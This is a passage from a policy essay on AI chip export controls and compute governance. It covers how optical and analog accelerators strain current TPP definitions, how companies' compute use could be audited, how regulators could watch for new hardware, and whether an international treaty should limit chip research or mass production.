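China still relies mainly on digital chips to replace Nvidia's. By 2024, Huawei was supplying about 4% of the world's new AI computing capacity, while optical processors supplied almost none. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also make GPUs, and even the brain-inspired SpikingBrain models were trained on MetaX GPUs. Judging by what these companies produce, China must be investing far more in digital accelerators than in optical ones. A buyer cut off from Nvidia still has good reasons to want chips that run existing models.

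So the more likely result of the controls in the next few years is a second supplier of digital chips, outside American control. Computing power would be as easy to count as before, but the supply chain would be less concentrated. The January 2026 rule makes this less likely, because a Chinese company that can get a licence for H200s has less need of either alternative. It also gives that company more computing power now, which the controls were meant to prevent.

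### Broader definitions

The simplest repair to the American rule would be to delete the word "digital". The difficulty is deciding what then counts as an operation. An ordinary glass lens, suitably arranged, performs a Fourier transform on an image. For an image of a million pixels, writing that transform as a full matrix would take 10¹² multiply-and-add steps. At a thousand images a second and 8-bit precision, the formula gives the lens a TPP of

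$$2\times1{,}000\times8=16{,}000,$$

slightly more than an H100. The lens is not an integrated circuit, so the rule would not cover it, but an equivalent component on an optical chip might qualify. Such a component always performs the same transform and could not run an AI model by itself.

A workable definition would probably have to require that users can set the weights. It would also need a rule for precision, since an analog chip has noise instead of a fixed number of bits. One option is to measure performance by running standard AI models on the complete system, at a stated accuracy. This would treat all hardware alike and include the overhead of conversion and memory. Testing takes more work than reading a data sheet, though, and a manufacturer could make a chip look worse than it is by submitting it with bad software. Such tests would therefore make sense only for hardware that the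 present formula cannot handle.

The same problem affects proposals to monitor how AI companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log all their computing by chip type and purpose, then publish audited totals. In their example, research to make AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

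Their system already has to combine Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, which differ greatly in speed. Adding a rival chip would require an accurate rate for converting its output into H100-equivalents. If auditors credited an optical processor with only a tenth of its real output, a company could report that 20,000 H100-equivalents were doing research when the true figure was 200,000. An error like that would far exceed the 6%, so auditors would need to test unfamiliar hardware themselves before companies installed much of it.

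### Watching for new hardware

Regulators should have time to do this, because even a rival whose shipments grew tenfold every year would probably need about five years to reach a tenth of the market. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technologies periodically, and every year or two would be often enough for most of this period.

The clearest warnings would be a measurement showing that a complete rival system uses little energy per token, a large order from an AI company, or a finished model trained from the start on the new hardware.

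Some of what this requires already exists. Under the 2025 rule, certain chip designers must give information about their products to the factory, which passes it on to BIS. Officials could easily add a question about optical and analog components. The main gap is hardware that never passes through an advanced factory, such as probabilistic chips made on an older production line.

Better monitoring would also help forecasting, which matters because a jump in computing power is most dangerous if nobody outside the company expects it. But monitoring could expose trade secrets. A start-up's main asset may be a design that a larger competitor could copy, so the regulator would have to keep the information confidential.

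### Should a treaty limit chip research?

Some researchers want an international agreement to slow AI down for many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate such an agreement with China. Lifland thinks that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take longer than America's lead over China would allow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

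A long-lasting agreement would have to account for improving hardware. If the performance of digital chips per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, a given amount of computing would cost about 1/58 as much after ten years. Thousands of companies might then be able to afford a training run that only a few could afford at the start. An agreement that monitored existing chips but ignored new ones would get weaker every year, and a successful alternative to today's chips could weaken it suddenly.

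Limiting research is a poor way to prevent this. A laboratory can test an optical multiplier on a bench, without a large building or much electricity, so inspectors would lose the visibility that makes chips attractive to regulate. The research also has many other uses, since optical components carry data between chips and across oceans, and analog circuits read sensors. A ban broad enough to stop optical AI processors would obstruct much of this work. Researchers could easily evade a narrower ban by describing their project differently.

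Limits on volume production look more practical. A prototype with a few thousand weights cannot train a dangerous model, and scaling it up takes factories, suppliers and large orders, which are easier to detect. An agreement could leave research unrestricted but require inspection before any new kind of AI hardware went into mass production. This would still be intrusive, and it would depend on governments noticing a military factory that made the chips in secret.

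Stopping only the research into rival hardware would be hard to justify. It would let the hardware that runs today's most capable models keep improving, while adding legal lock-in to the existing economic lock-in. If one of the alternatives would later have proved cheaper or more energy-efficient, blocking it would be a clear case of the avoidable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis thought was rare in markets.

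### Who pays, and who gains power?

Even modest controls have drawbacks. When the US government revised its chip controls in 2023, one commenter warned that covering less sensitive items would lead foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts. Officials refused to narrow the rules, which they said were tailored to the security risk. The warning deserves more weight for rival hardware, because no country yet dominates it. A start-up that faced licence delays on its first hundred machines could develop them in another country, and the government that imposed the controls would no longer be able to monitor the technology.

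Controls also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and already have approved suppliers. If only the five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity could easily get permission to use new hardware, a cheaper kind of chip might strengthen their position instead of helping competitors enter the market. Governments would also gain power, since an agency that decides who may use large amounts of computing can favour its allies or punish its critics.

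To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, protect privacy, and require legal safeguards for decisions. They would use controls on chips only where society cannot safely wait until harm has occurred. Exempting small-scale computing requires defining how much computing counts as small, which is easy for GPUs and hard for most of their rivals. A fair measure of new hardware's computing power would therefore protect universities and start-ups as much as it helped regulators.
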